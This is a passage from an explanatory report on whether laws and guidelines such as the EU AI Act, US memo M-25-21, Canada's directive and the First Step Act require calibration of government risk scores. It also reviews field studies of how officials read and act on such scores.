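The table compares five sets of public rules and TRIPOD+AI, a guideline for medical studies. It marks calibration as implied if the wording is hard to satisfy without knowing how often the outcome occurs at a given score.

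| Rule | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Not yet applicable | Implied |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Applicable | Absent |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal institutions | Applicable, amended in June 2025 | Absent from the text before the amendments |
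| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Central government | Applicable as policy, not statute | Absent |
| US First Step Act | The Attorney General | Applicable | Implied, for groups |
| TRIPOD+AI | Nobody | Guidance | Named |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's accuracy rules bind the provider, the organization that develops a system or puts its name on it. The amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 13*, requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers", the organizations that use it, "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider's instructions must include "the level of accuracy, including its metrics" and, "when appropriate", performance for specific groups.

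Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the European Commission's *Recital 74* says depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art. But the appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* points out that the Act does not clearly define accuracy. A supplier might therefore declare only an AUC.

The better legal argument for calibration rests on the duty to make the output interpretable. An inspector who sees "30%" can't interpret it without knowing whether about 30% of such claims contain an overpayment. The argument is weaker when a supplier labels its scores "priority 1 to 10", because the supplier isn't presenting them as probabilities.

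Nobody has to comply with these two articles yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include public authorities' decisions to grant or reclaim benefits and several uses in law enforcement. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. A system already in use on the relevant date must comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits agency that installs a classifier in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design therefore has almost three years to comply.

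The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the burden on companies partly to delays in preparing technical standards. The new dates are nevertheless fixed regardless of when the standards appear, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

The content of those standards may matter more than the wording of the Act. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that a provider is presumed compliant if it follows a standard the EU has published in its Official Journal. If the accuracy standard left out calibration, a provider could report other measures and still be presumed compliant. The Commission must also publish guidance on monitoring systems after their release, with a template, by 2 September 2027. It would help a lot if that template included a line for observed and expected outcomes.

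The Omnibus also makes it easier to check calibration by group. To draw separate curves by ethnicity or health, an agency needs data that European privacy law protects strictly. A new Article 4a lets providers and deployers process such data to detect and correct bias, if no other data will do. The article explicitly does not oblige deployers to look for bias. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. This deletion rule suits a single audit better than yearly monitoring, for which an agency may have to collect the data again.

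### Whether a simple formula counts as AI

All of this applies only to AI systems, and it is disputed whether a logistic regression like Cnaf's is one. The Act defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". In guidelines from February 2025, the Commission placed some uses of linear and logistic regression outside this definition because they do not go beyond basic data processing. But the same guidelines treat learning from labelled examples as a typical AI technique, and Cnaf's regression got its weights from 12,000 labelled files. The guidelines are not binding, so the courts will have to decide.

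There are reasonable arguments for the narrow reading. Agencies used fitted formulas for decades before anyone called them AI, a clerk can calculate such a score by hand, and a definition that covered every fitted line would include many ordinary spreadsheets. But the type of formula makes no difference to a person whose score is wrong. In US veterans' hospitals, both logistic regressions and neural networks came to overestimate the risk of kidney injury. A narrow reading would also give suppliers a reason to choose regressions, which might not be bad, because simple formulas are easier to check.

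The Omnibus adds a list of system types for the bodies that will certify AI. The list includes expert systems and machine learning on structured data, and sets no minimum complexity. This only slightly supports the broad reading, because the list sorts systems that already count as AI.

American and Canadian rules largely avoid the problem. The Executive Office of the President's *Memo 25-21* (2025) states that "no system should be considered too simple to qualify as covered AI", although it excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers "any system, tool, or statistical model" used in an administrative decision about a client. Canada's approach makes the most sense for a rule about wrong probabilities, because it would cover even a points table that a committee drew up by hand, whose scores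 are at least as likely to be miscalibrated as those of a model trained on data.

### The American memorandum

Memo M-25-21 binds federal agencies but not states, cities or their courts. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. AI used in determinations about recidivism, parole or continued eligibility for benefits is presumed to be high-impact.

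For these uses, agencies must:

- test the system before deployment, in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes;
- complete an impact assessment, which someone in the agency who did not work on the system reviews and the official who accepts the risk signs;
- monitor for changes in the system, its context and its data;
- offer the people affected a timely human review and, when appropriate, an appeal.

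An agency that doesn't comply "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality", unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver or the use is a small pilot. The benefits office's report would supply much of the evidence for the first three duties. But under the memo, an agency can support the expected benefit with "specific metrics or qualitative analysis", so a single error rate might be enough. Other useful practices, such as checking that suppliers haven't trained a system on the test data, are only recommendations.

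The deadline for compliance was 3 April 2026. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done, but some did not respond (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Energy had relabelled its two deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact, which exempted them. The Justice Department, which is responsible for PATTERN, had not published an updated inventory or answered FedScoop's questions.

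A later interpretation could take more systems out of the high-impact category. ExecutiveGov's *OPM Urges Federal Agencies to Advance AI Use in Hiring* reports guidance from the government's personnel office that an output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the underlying data and reasoning. The guidance concerns hiring, but a benefits agency could similarly argue that its inspectors read every file before deciding.

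The argument is incomplete because the inspector's review, which protects a claimant from a wrong finding, happens only after the score has determined who is inspected. Nobody reviews the claims that score below the threshold. Under the memo, a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it.

### Canada, Britain and the First Step Act

Canada's directive covers decisions about benefits and decisions to investigate someone, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The version before the 2025 amendments requires institutions to test data and models "for unintended biases", monitor outcomes on a schedule, and publish information on how effective the system is. It does not specify a measure for any of these duties. The peer review is the most promising place for a calibration curve, and the government's *Guide to Peer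 Review of Automated Decision Systems* describes it as compulsory from the second of four impact levels. The institution must publish the review or a plain-language summary before the system goes into use, so outsiders could see whether the reviewers had looked at calibration.

The June 2025 amendments strengthened testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. Before the amendments, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposed, among other changes, that a senior official approve a summary of how each system is fair and effective before the system launches. A one-page report would work well as that summary.

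Britain's central government departments must publish a record, using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. The standard's template has a field for the model's performance but does not require calibration results, so a department could enter an accuracy figure alone. The Ministry of Justice went well beyond this when it revalidated its probation scores, reporting predicted and proven reoffending rates for each risk band.

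The First Step Act of 2018, the oldest of these rules, comes closest to requiring a calibration check. It requires the Attorney General to review the prison risk tool every year and publish the results. The review must include a statistical validation and an evaluation of "rates of recidivism among similarly classified prisoners to identify any unwarranted disparities". This means checking whether people in the same risk category reoffend at the same rate in every demographic group. The law also requires updates to the tool that reduce any such disparities as far as possible.

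The law's wording covers only differences between groups, so the review could miss an error that affected everyone equally. The reviews have also fallen behind schedule despite the requirement, and the latest one dates from August 2024. Still, the public knows how large PATTERN's racial gaps are because of this sentence in the law.

### Medicine and technical standards

Medical researchers have the most explicit guidance. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for studies that develop or test a clinical prediction model. It recommends that researchers state how they measured performance (for example, discrimination, calibration and clinical utility) and report the results with confidence intervals, including for important groups of patients. It sets no minimum standard of performance, so a study can report very poor calibration and still meet every item, and a hospital can still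 buy the model.

Explicit guidance has not made calibration reporting routine. *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression* (Christodoulou et al., 2019) examined 71 studies, of which 64 reported the AUC but 56 did not address calibration. The 2026 appraisal of antibiotic-resistance models found a similar imbalance. The two reviews cover different fields, so they don't establish a trend. Many of the studies are older than TRIPOD+AI, but its 2015 predecessor already recommended reporting calibration.

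Nobody appears to have made a similar count for government registers. One would be feasible, at least in the United States. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that the country's public inventory for 2025 lists about 3,600 uses of AI. Most of those are pilots or not yet deployed, so a researcher could start with the high-impact uses already in operation.

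General technical standards help a buyer less. ISO/IEC TS 4213, a 2022 international specification for testing classifiers, concentrates on measures such as precision, recall and the area under the curve, which are useful for comparing how well two products sort the same cases. An agency that acts on a threshold based on the consequences of errors also needs the calibration curve, and should write it into the contract instead of relying on a reference to the standard.

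### The case against mandatory disclosure

A duty to publish calibration results would burden small agencies most. The benefits office's random checks of low-scoring claims cost 32,500, while its classifier gained 50,000. An office with 1,000 claims would gain only 5,000 but would still need about 290 checks, costing about 22,000, to measure the overpayment rate as precisely. European lawmakers have partly accepted arguments of this kind, and the Omnibus lets smaller companies submit simplified documentation.

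Offices that use the same tool could share a test, but pooled results can hide local errors, as happened with the Public Safety Assessment in places where violent reoffending is rare. Small offices could also run a cheaper test that covers only scores near the threshold. If even that test costs more than the classifier is worth, the office has a good reason not to use it.

Suppliers object that disclosure would expose their trade secrets. *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance* (Collins, 2026) reports that the American government cautioned agencies buying language models against demanding sensitive technical material. But a calibration curve contains no code or weights. An agency needs only the scores and outcomes to draw one, and it normally has both. Under M-25-21, an agency without access to the model can submit test cases and observe the outputs, or give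 the supplier data and obtain the results.

The objection is stronger against publishing the formula itself. Yet the Dutch Inspectorate could find OxRec's software faults because it had the formula, and a calibration curve would have taken years to reveal some of them. Canada's directive offers a compromise in which the government keeps the right to test proprietary systems and authorize outside reviewers, but doesn't have to publish the code.

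Disclosure might also help people game the system, because claimants who knew which inputs raised their scores could change what they report. A calibration curve doesn't reveal those inputs, but group results may show that inspectors rarely check certain kinds of claim. An office worried about this could give the detailed results to an auditor and publish only a summary.

The greater danger is that suppliers may game the report by choosing a favourable test sample, or bins that make the calibration error look small. The agency should draw the sample itself and choose the measures before it sees any results. It should also publish the number of cases and outcomes at each score, so others can recalculate the figures.

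The hardest objection to answer is that the page can falsely reassure officials. A ratio of 1.00 doesn't show that inspectors record every overpayment or that the costs used to set the threshold are right. It also doesn't show that an intervention helps anyone, as Wisconsin's dropout warnings illustrate. Officials may still take the ratio as proof that the system is sound, complete the page once and stop asking questions. The entries for the outcome, the last check and the suspension trigger reduce this risk, but only if someone has the authority to act on them.

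Agencies can also give false reassurance without publishing anything, and disclosure makes such claims easier to catch. A NASA spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's one high-impact use of AI had the proper guardrails, but NASA's public inventory listed the monitoring procedures as still in development and the independent review as not yet completed.

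## Whether officials decide better when shown probabilities and uncertainty

A calibrated score of 30% helps an inspector only if the inspector understands it, decides differently because of it, and gets a better result by doing so. Most studies test only one or two of these steps, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the next.

### How staff read a score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners and their supervisors decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since 2016 they have seen a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which estimates the chance that a child will be placed outside the home within two years. The score, from 1 to 20, shows which of 20 ranked groups the prediction falls into, so a 20 means the highest-risk group rather than a 20% chance of placement.

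Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, interviewed 12 of these screeners and supervisors. All five who were asked thought the tool predicted a different kind of risk from the one they assessed. Two said they looked for danger to the child over the next days or months, not the chance of removal over years. Better calibration wouldn't fix this mismatch, because the score would still predict a different outcome.

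The researchers also showed staff a sketch of the score with a probability curve around it. One screener mistakenly thought the curve reflected how many earlier reports about the family had been confirmed. Two supervisors said they would use only the curve's peak, and one screener expected the curve to be confusing. Two others said a wide curve might make them read the file more closely.

Staff preferred a list of what made a case unusual. One screener recalled a child with serious behavioural problems who had received help in another county. The tool had no record of that help and gave a low score, but staff had to send an investigator anyway. These interviews show how people misread a display, but not how often they do so or what staff would do with a real one.

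### Ways of showing the same score

The benefits office could show a 30% chance of an overpayment in several ways.

| Format | What the inspector sees | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour band | Amber | Quick to read; works well if the colour changes at the threshold | 26% and 49% may look the same |
| Points | 16 out of 20 | Shows the order of claims | Easily mistaken for a probability |
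| Percentage | 30% | The inspector can compare it with the threshold | Doesn't say 30% of what |
| Frequency | 30 of 100 claims with this score contain an overpayment | Names the group and the outcome | Takes longer to read |
| Range | 30%, probably between 20% and 40% | Shows how much the office knows | Staff may ignore it or misread it |
| Words | "Fairly likely" | Needs no numbers | Different readers attach different numbers to it |

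Risk words and bands can mislead even trained staff. Dutch probation tools, for example, used "high" for very different risks. Giving a frequency avoids that problem, but some officials object to comparing a case with similar past ones. When Kawakami and colleagues proposed showing the outcomes of similar cases, a supervisor replied, "Why do I care what's similar? It's not this case." However, six of the nine people they asked thought such cases would be at least somewhat useful.

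Field studies provide little evidence for choosing between these formats. In the two randomized trials described below, officials saw points or ranks, as they do in Allegheny County, so the results don't show how officials would respond to a calibrated percentage.

### Trust and prediction sets

People should trust a classifier more on the cases where it is more likely to be right. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) found that showing the model's confidence in each prediction could help people do this, while explanations of individual predictions had no noticeable effect. But better-placed trust doesn't always lead to better decisions. If the cases that are hard for the model are also hard for the person, the person can't do much when the model's confidence is low.

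Conformal prediction produces lists of possible labels, called prediction sets, which show uncertainty without a percentage. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested them in a preregistered trial with 450 paid volunteers. The tasks were to name objects in briefly shown photographs, label the emotion in online comments, and classify names in sentences. Some volunteers worked without help, some saw the model's three most likely labels, and some saw a prediction set, which was shorter when the model was more certain. Both kinds of list contained the right label about equally often.

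Conformal sets led to more correct answers than fixed lists in all three tasks. For emotions, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with fixed lists. Volunteers were clearly faster with conformal sets only when classifying names.

Volunteers' trust also roughly matched the sets' reliability. In the emotion task, the researchers told volunteers that the sets contained the right label about 92% of the time, and volunteers chose a label from the set 92% of the time. But 41% of their answers were wrong and only 8% came from outside the set, so most mistakes came from picking a wrong label within it. The model's top choice was right 67.2% of the time, so volunteers would have done better if they had always accepted it. The same was true in the task with names, but not in the one with photographs.

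The trial shows that a list of varying length can help members of the public more than one of fixed length. It didn't compare sets with percentages or test officials. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that it is still unclear how sets affect decisions compared with other displays, or how a person should best use one. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) combines a set proposed by the person with one from the model.

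### When calibrated scores fail a sensible inspector

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that even perfectly calibrated scores can lead a sensible person to the wrong decisions. They assume that a rational person who acts on one case also acts on any case that both she and the classifier consider at least as risky.

| Score | Inspector's own view | Claims | With an overpayment | Share |
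|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Not suspicious | 750 | 100 | 13% |
| 20% | Suspicious | 250 | 100 | 40% |
| 30% | Not suspicious | 500 | 200 | 40% |
| 30% | Suspicious | 500 | 100 | 20% |

The scores are calibrated, since 20% of the claims scored at 20% contain an overpayment and 30% of those scored at 30% do. The inspector's suspicions are also slightly informative, because 27% of the claims she suspects contain an overpayment, compared with 24% of the others. But among claims scored at 30%, those she suspects are less likely to contain an overpayment. This could happen if messy paperwork made her suspicious, and the high-scoring claimants with messy paperwork were the ones who had sent in every payslip.

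With a threshold of 25%, the office should check the two groups at 40%, for a gain of 45,000. That means the inspector would have to check suspicious claims scored at 20% but not those scored at 30%, which looks absurd without the last column. If she acts consistently on both signals, she can gain at most 35,000, by checking every group except the first.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call scores aligned if the outcome never becomes less common as the score and the person's own confidence rise. An agency can align its scores by multicalibrating them, which here means calibrating them within each level of the person's confidence. The office would record the inspector's view first and then show her 13%, 20% or 40%, so that she would only have to apply the threshold. The office would need enough checked claims for every combination of score and view.

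The same researchers tested the idea with 703 people in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025). Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black, and stated their confidence. They then saw a computer's probability and could change their guess. The computer was perfectly calibrated in three groups, but the researchers varied the alignment by biasing which cards players saw. When players' first guess was not the best one, those in the two better-aligned groups switched to the best one at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the third.

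That comparison changed the players' own information as well as the alignment. In a fourth group, the researchers kept the cards of the worst-aligned group and adjusted only the computer's probabilities. Players then made the best guess about two percentage points more often. This result is a better guide to what an agency might gain by adjusting its scores, although the adjustment removed only about 40% of the largest misalignment.

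Alignment could also make it easier to learn from experience. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, measure the expected loss over T decisions compared with someone who already knows the best policy. If there are H levels of personal confidence and B possible scores, this loss can grow at least as fast as

√(H × B × T)

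With perfect alignment, a learner can keep it to about

√(H × T × log T)

The number of scores no longer matters because the learner needs only one cut-off for each level of confidence. With four levels and 100 scores, the learner has to learn four cut-offs instead of what to do in each of 400 combinations. In tests on data from two earlier studies, assuming perfect alignment could still help when alignment was only approximate. But the learners in those tests were algorithms, so the results don't show that people learn faster. The theory also assumes that the learner learns the outcome of every decision, but an inspector never learns the outcome for claims left unchecked.

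### Whether officials change their decisions

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent field experiment, found that officials barely responded to differences between scores. The study took place at a selective American university that received 19,545 applications. The researchers built two models that scored each applicant's chance of admission from 1 to 10. The models were similarly accurate but gave different scores to 73% of applicants. For each applicant, admissions officers were randomly assigned to see one model's score.

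Where the models disagreed, the university admitted 4.4% of applicants whose officers saw the higher score and 4.0% of those whose officers saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could be due to chance (95% interval about −0.2 to 1.1). Lee and colleagues conclude that which score officers saw had little effect on admissions. The average effect was small in percentage points, but at the top of the interval, the higher score would have raised an applicant's chance of admission by more than a quarter.

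The models predicted the university's own past decisions, mostly from material the officers also read, so the scores may have added little to what the officers already knew. The experiment also can't show whether having a score is better than having none, since every applicant had one.

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested whether having a risk score affects court decisions. The county used the Public Safety Assessment, which rates an arrested person's risk of missing a court date and risk of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and flags a high risk of violence. A formula then turned these ratings into a recommendation to release the person without payment or require cash bail. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the trial randomized whether the court saw the assessment and recommendation at a hearing.

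Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 cases from the trial. Seeing the recommendation increased the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points, from about 70% to 75%. The share of people who had to pay bail hardly changed, at 25.2% without the tool and 25.6% with it. The tool therefore affected who had to pay more than how many did. A single judge made all these decisions, according to Harvard (2024), so other judges might respond differently.

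Lee and colleagues summarize studies from other courts. In Virginia, judges gave longer sentences to people with higher risk scores, but were lenient towards young defendants despite high scores and used the scores less over time. In Kentucky, judges were more likely to override the recommended bail conditions with harsher ones for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. An agency should record overrides by group, because staff may apply even an accurate score unevenly.

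Seeing a risk score can also change how people weigh risk against other considerations, as it did in laboratory experiments by Green and Chen, which Lee and colleagues cite. This could undermine a policy's goals even when predictions became more accurate. Suppose the benefits office's inspectors see its calibrated scores and become so focused on overpayments that they check every claim scored at 10% or more. The office would then lose 40,000, as it did with the inflated scores, even though the inspectors understood the scores correctly.

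### Faulty scores in Allegheny County

People can misuse a score in two opposite ways. Automation bias is following a recommendation despite signs that it is wrong, and algorithm aversion is ignoring a useful tool after seeing it make mistakes. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used a technical fault in Allegheny County's tool to look for both in real decisions.

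Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. Most of the errors were small, but some moved a case across the threshold of 18 for predicted risk of placement outside the home. At or above that threshold, a screener needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The researchers could later calculate the correct scores and compare them with what staff had seen and done.

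Staff changed their decisions after the tool was introduced, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow it when the score was wrong, even when they needed approval to override it. They could also rely on the caller's account, which they had heard themselves, and on the family's records, which they could look up. An official who saw only the score would have had no way to notice the error.

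The study by De-Arteaga and colleagues is good evidence about experienced staff with time to read a file, but it doesn't show that people usually catch errors or that children were safer when staff overrode a wrong score. Lee and colleagues cite Sele and Chugunova, who found that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

Two studies of racial gaps in Allegheny County seem to conflict because they made different comparisons. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that introducing the tool did not significantly change racial gaps. Cheng and colleagues, cited by Lee and colleagues, compared staff decisions with what the tool would have done alone. Staff decisions produced a 9% gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases were sent for investigation, while the tool alone would have produced a 20% gap.

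### Whether outcomes improve

The Dane County trial, the strongest test of outcomes, found no improvement. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that 28% of people were accused of a new crime when the court had the tool and 27% when it didn't. The tool also made no significant difference to missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

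The tool changed decisions for some people. Among those rated 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% were released without payment with the tool and 58% without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge's error rate stayed the same, and that always following the tool would have required bail from more people who would have stayed out of trouble.

Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations: the scores separated high-risk and low-risk people poorly in Dane County, and bail had little effect. They estimate that only about 5% of people would behave differently depending on the bail decision. If the tool changed 6% of decisions and 5% of those people responded, it would affect the outcome in about three of every 1,000 cases. With about 950 cases in each group, as in the interim data, chance alone could produce a gap of four percentage points in new crimes. The trial would therefore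 have missed an effect that small even if every changed decision had been correct.

The trial therefore gives courts a reason to doubt this tool in this use, but it is weak evidence about scores in general. At the benefits office, a better choice of claims would directly increase the number of overpayments inspectors find. The office could test a new display by giving it to a random half of its inspectors. To detect a rise from 33% to 38% in the share of checks that find an overpayment, it would need about 1,400 checks in each group, or nearly two years' work. It would also need to check a random sample of the claims that each group chose not to check.

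### Showing uncertainty or hiding it

One objection to uncertainty figures is that they help officials avoid blame. Hartmann and Wenzelburger (2021), in *Uncertainty, risk and the use of algorithms in policy decisions*, explain that an official who follows a score can blame the software if the decision goes badly, while one who departs from it is personally exposed to blame. A range could protect officials even more, because almost any outcome is consistent with "between 20% and 40%".

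Hartmann and Wenzelburger looked for a desire to avoid blame among officials who use COMPAS in Eau Claire County, Wisconsin. The officials did not directly mention this motive, and it seemed to matter much less to them than having a statistical estimate where they used to have none. But they now relied heavily on the score, whereas before they had tended to lock people up when in doubt. The study covers only one county, and officials may be reluctant to admit to such a motive. In Allegheny County, staff told Kawakami and colleagues that they felt pressure not to disagree with their tool's score too often, even without an uncertainty figure on the screen.

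The other objection is that busy staff will ignore the figures. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely too much on decision aids. Ignoring a range can be sensible. In the earlier example, a claim's true rate was either 20% or 40%, and finding out which was worth at most 10 to the office. If an inspector's extra reading costs more than that, the inspector should use the 30% estimate.

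But hiding uncertainty leaves officials without a warning when they most need one. An inspector who sees only "30%" can't tell when the score rests on very few similar claims, and so has no reason to ask for payslips. The screener in Allegheny County knew about the child's treatment in another county, but someone with only the low score might have closed the case. Hiding uncertainty doesn't stop officials from deflecting blame either, since they can blame a bare number at least as easily.

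The case for showing uncertainty selectively is stronger. The office could leave the range off most claims. On the few where more information could change the decision, it could show a reason and an action, such as "No earnings records since March. Ask for payslips before relying on this score." The full range would stay in the file for auditors and for claimants who appeal. The interviews in Allegheny County support testing this design in a trial, but they don't establish that it works. One supervisor there rejected even a note about missing information, because anyone who read the report would already have noticed the gap.
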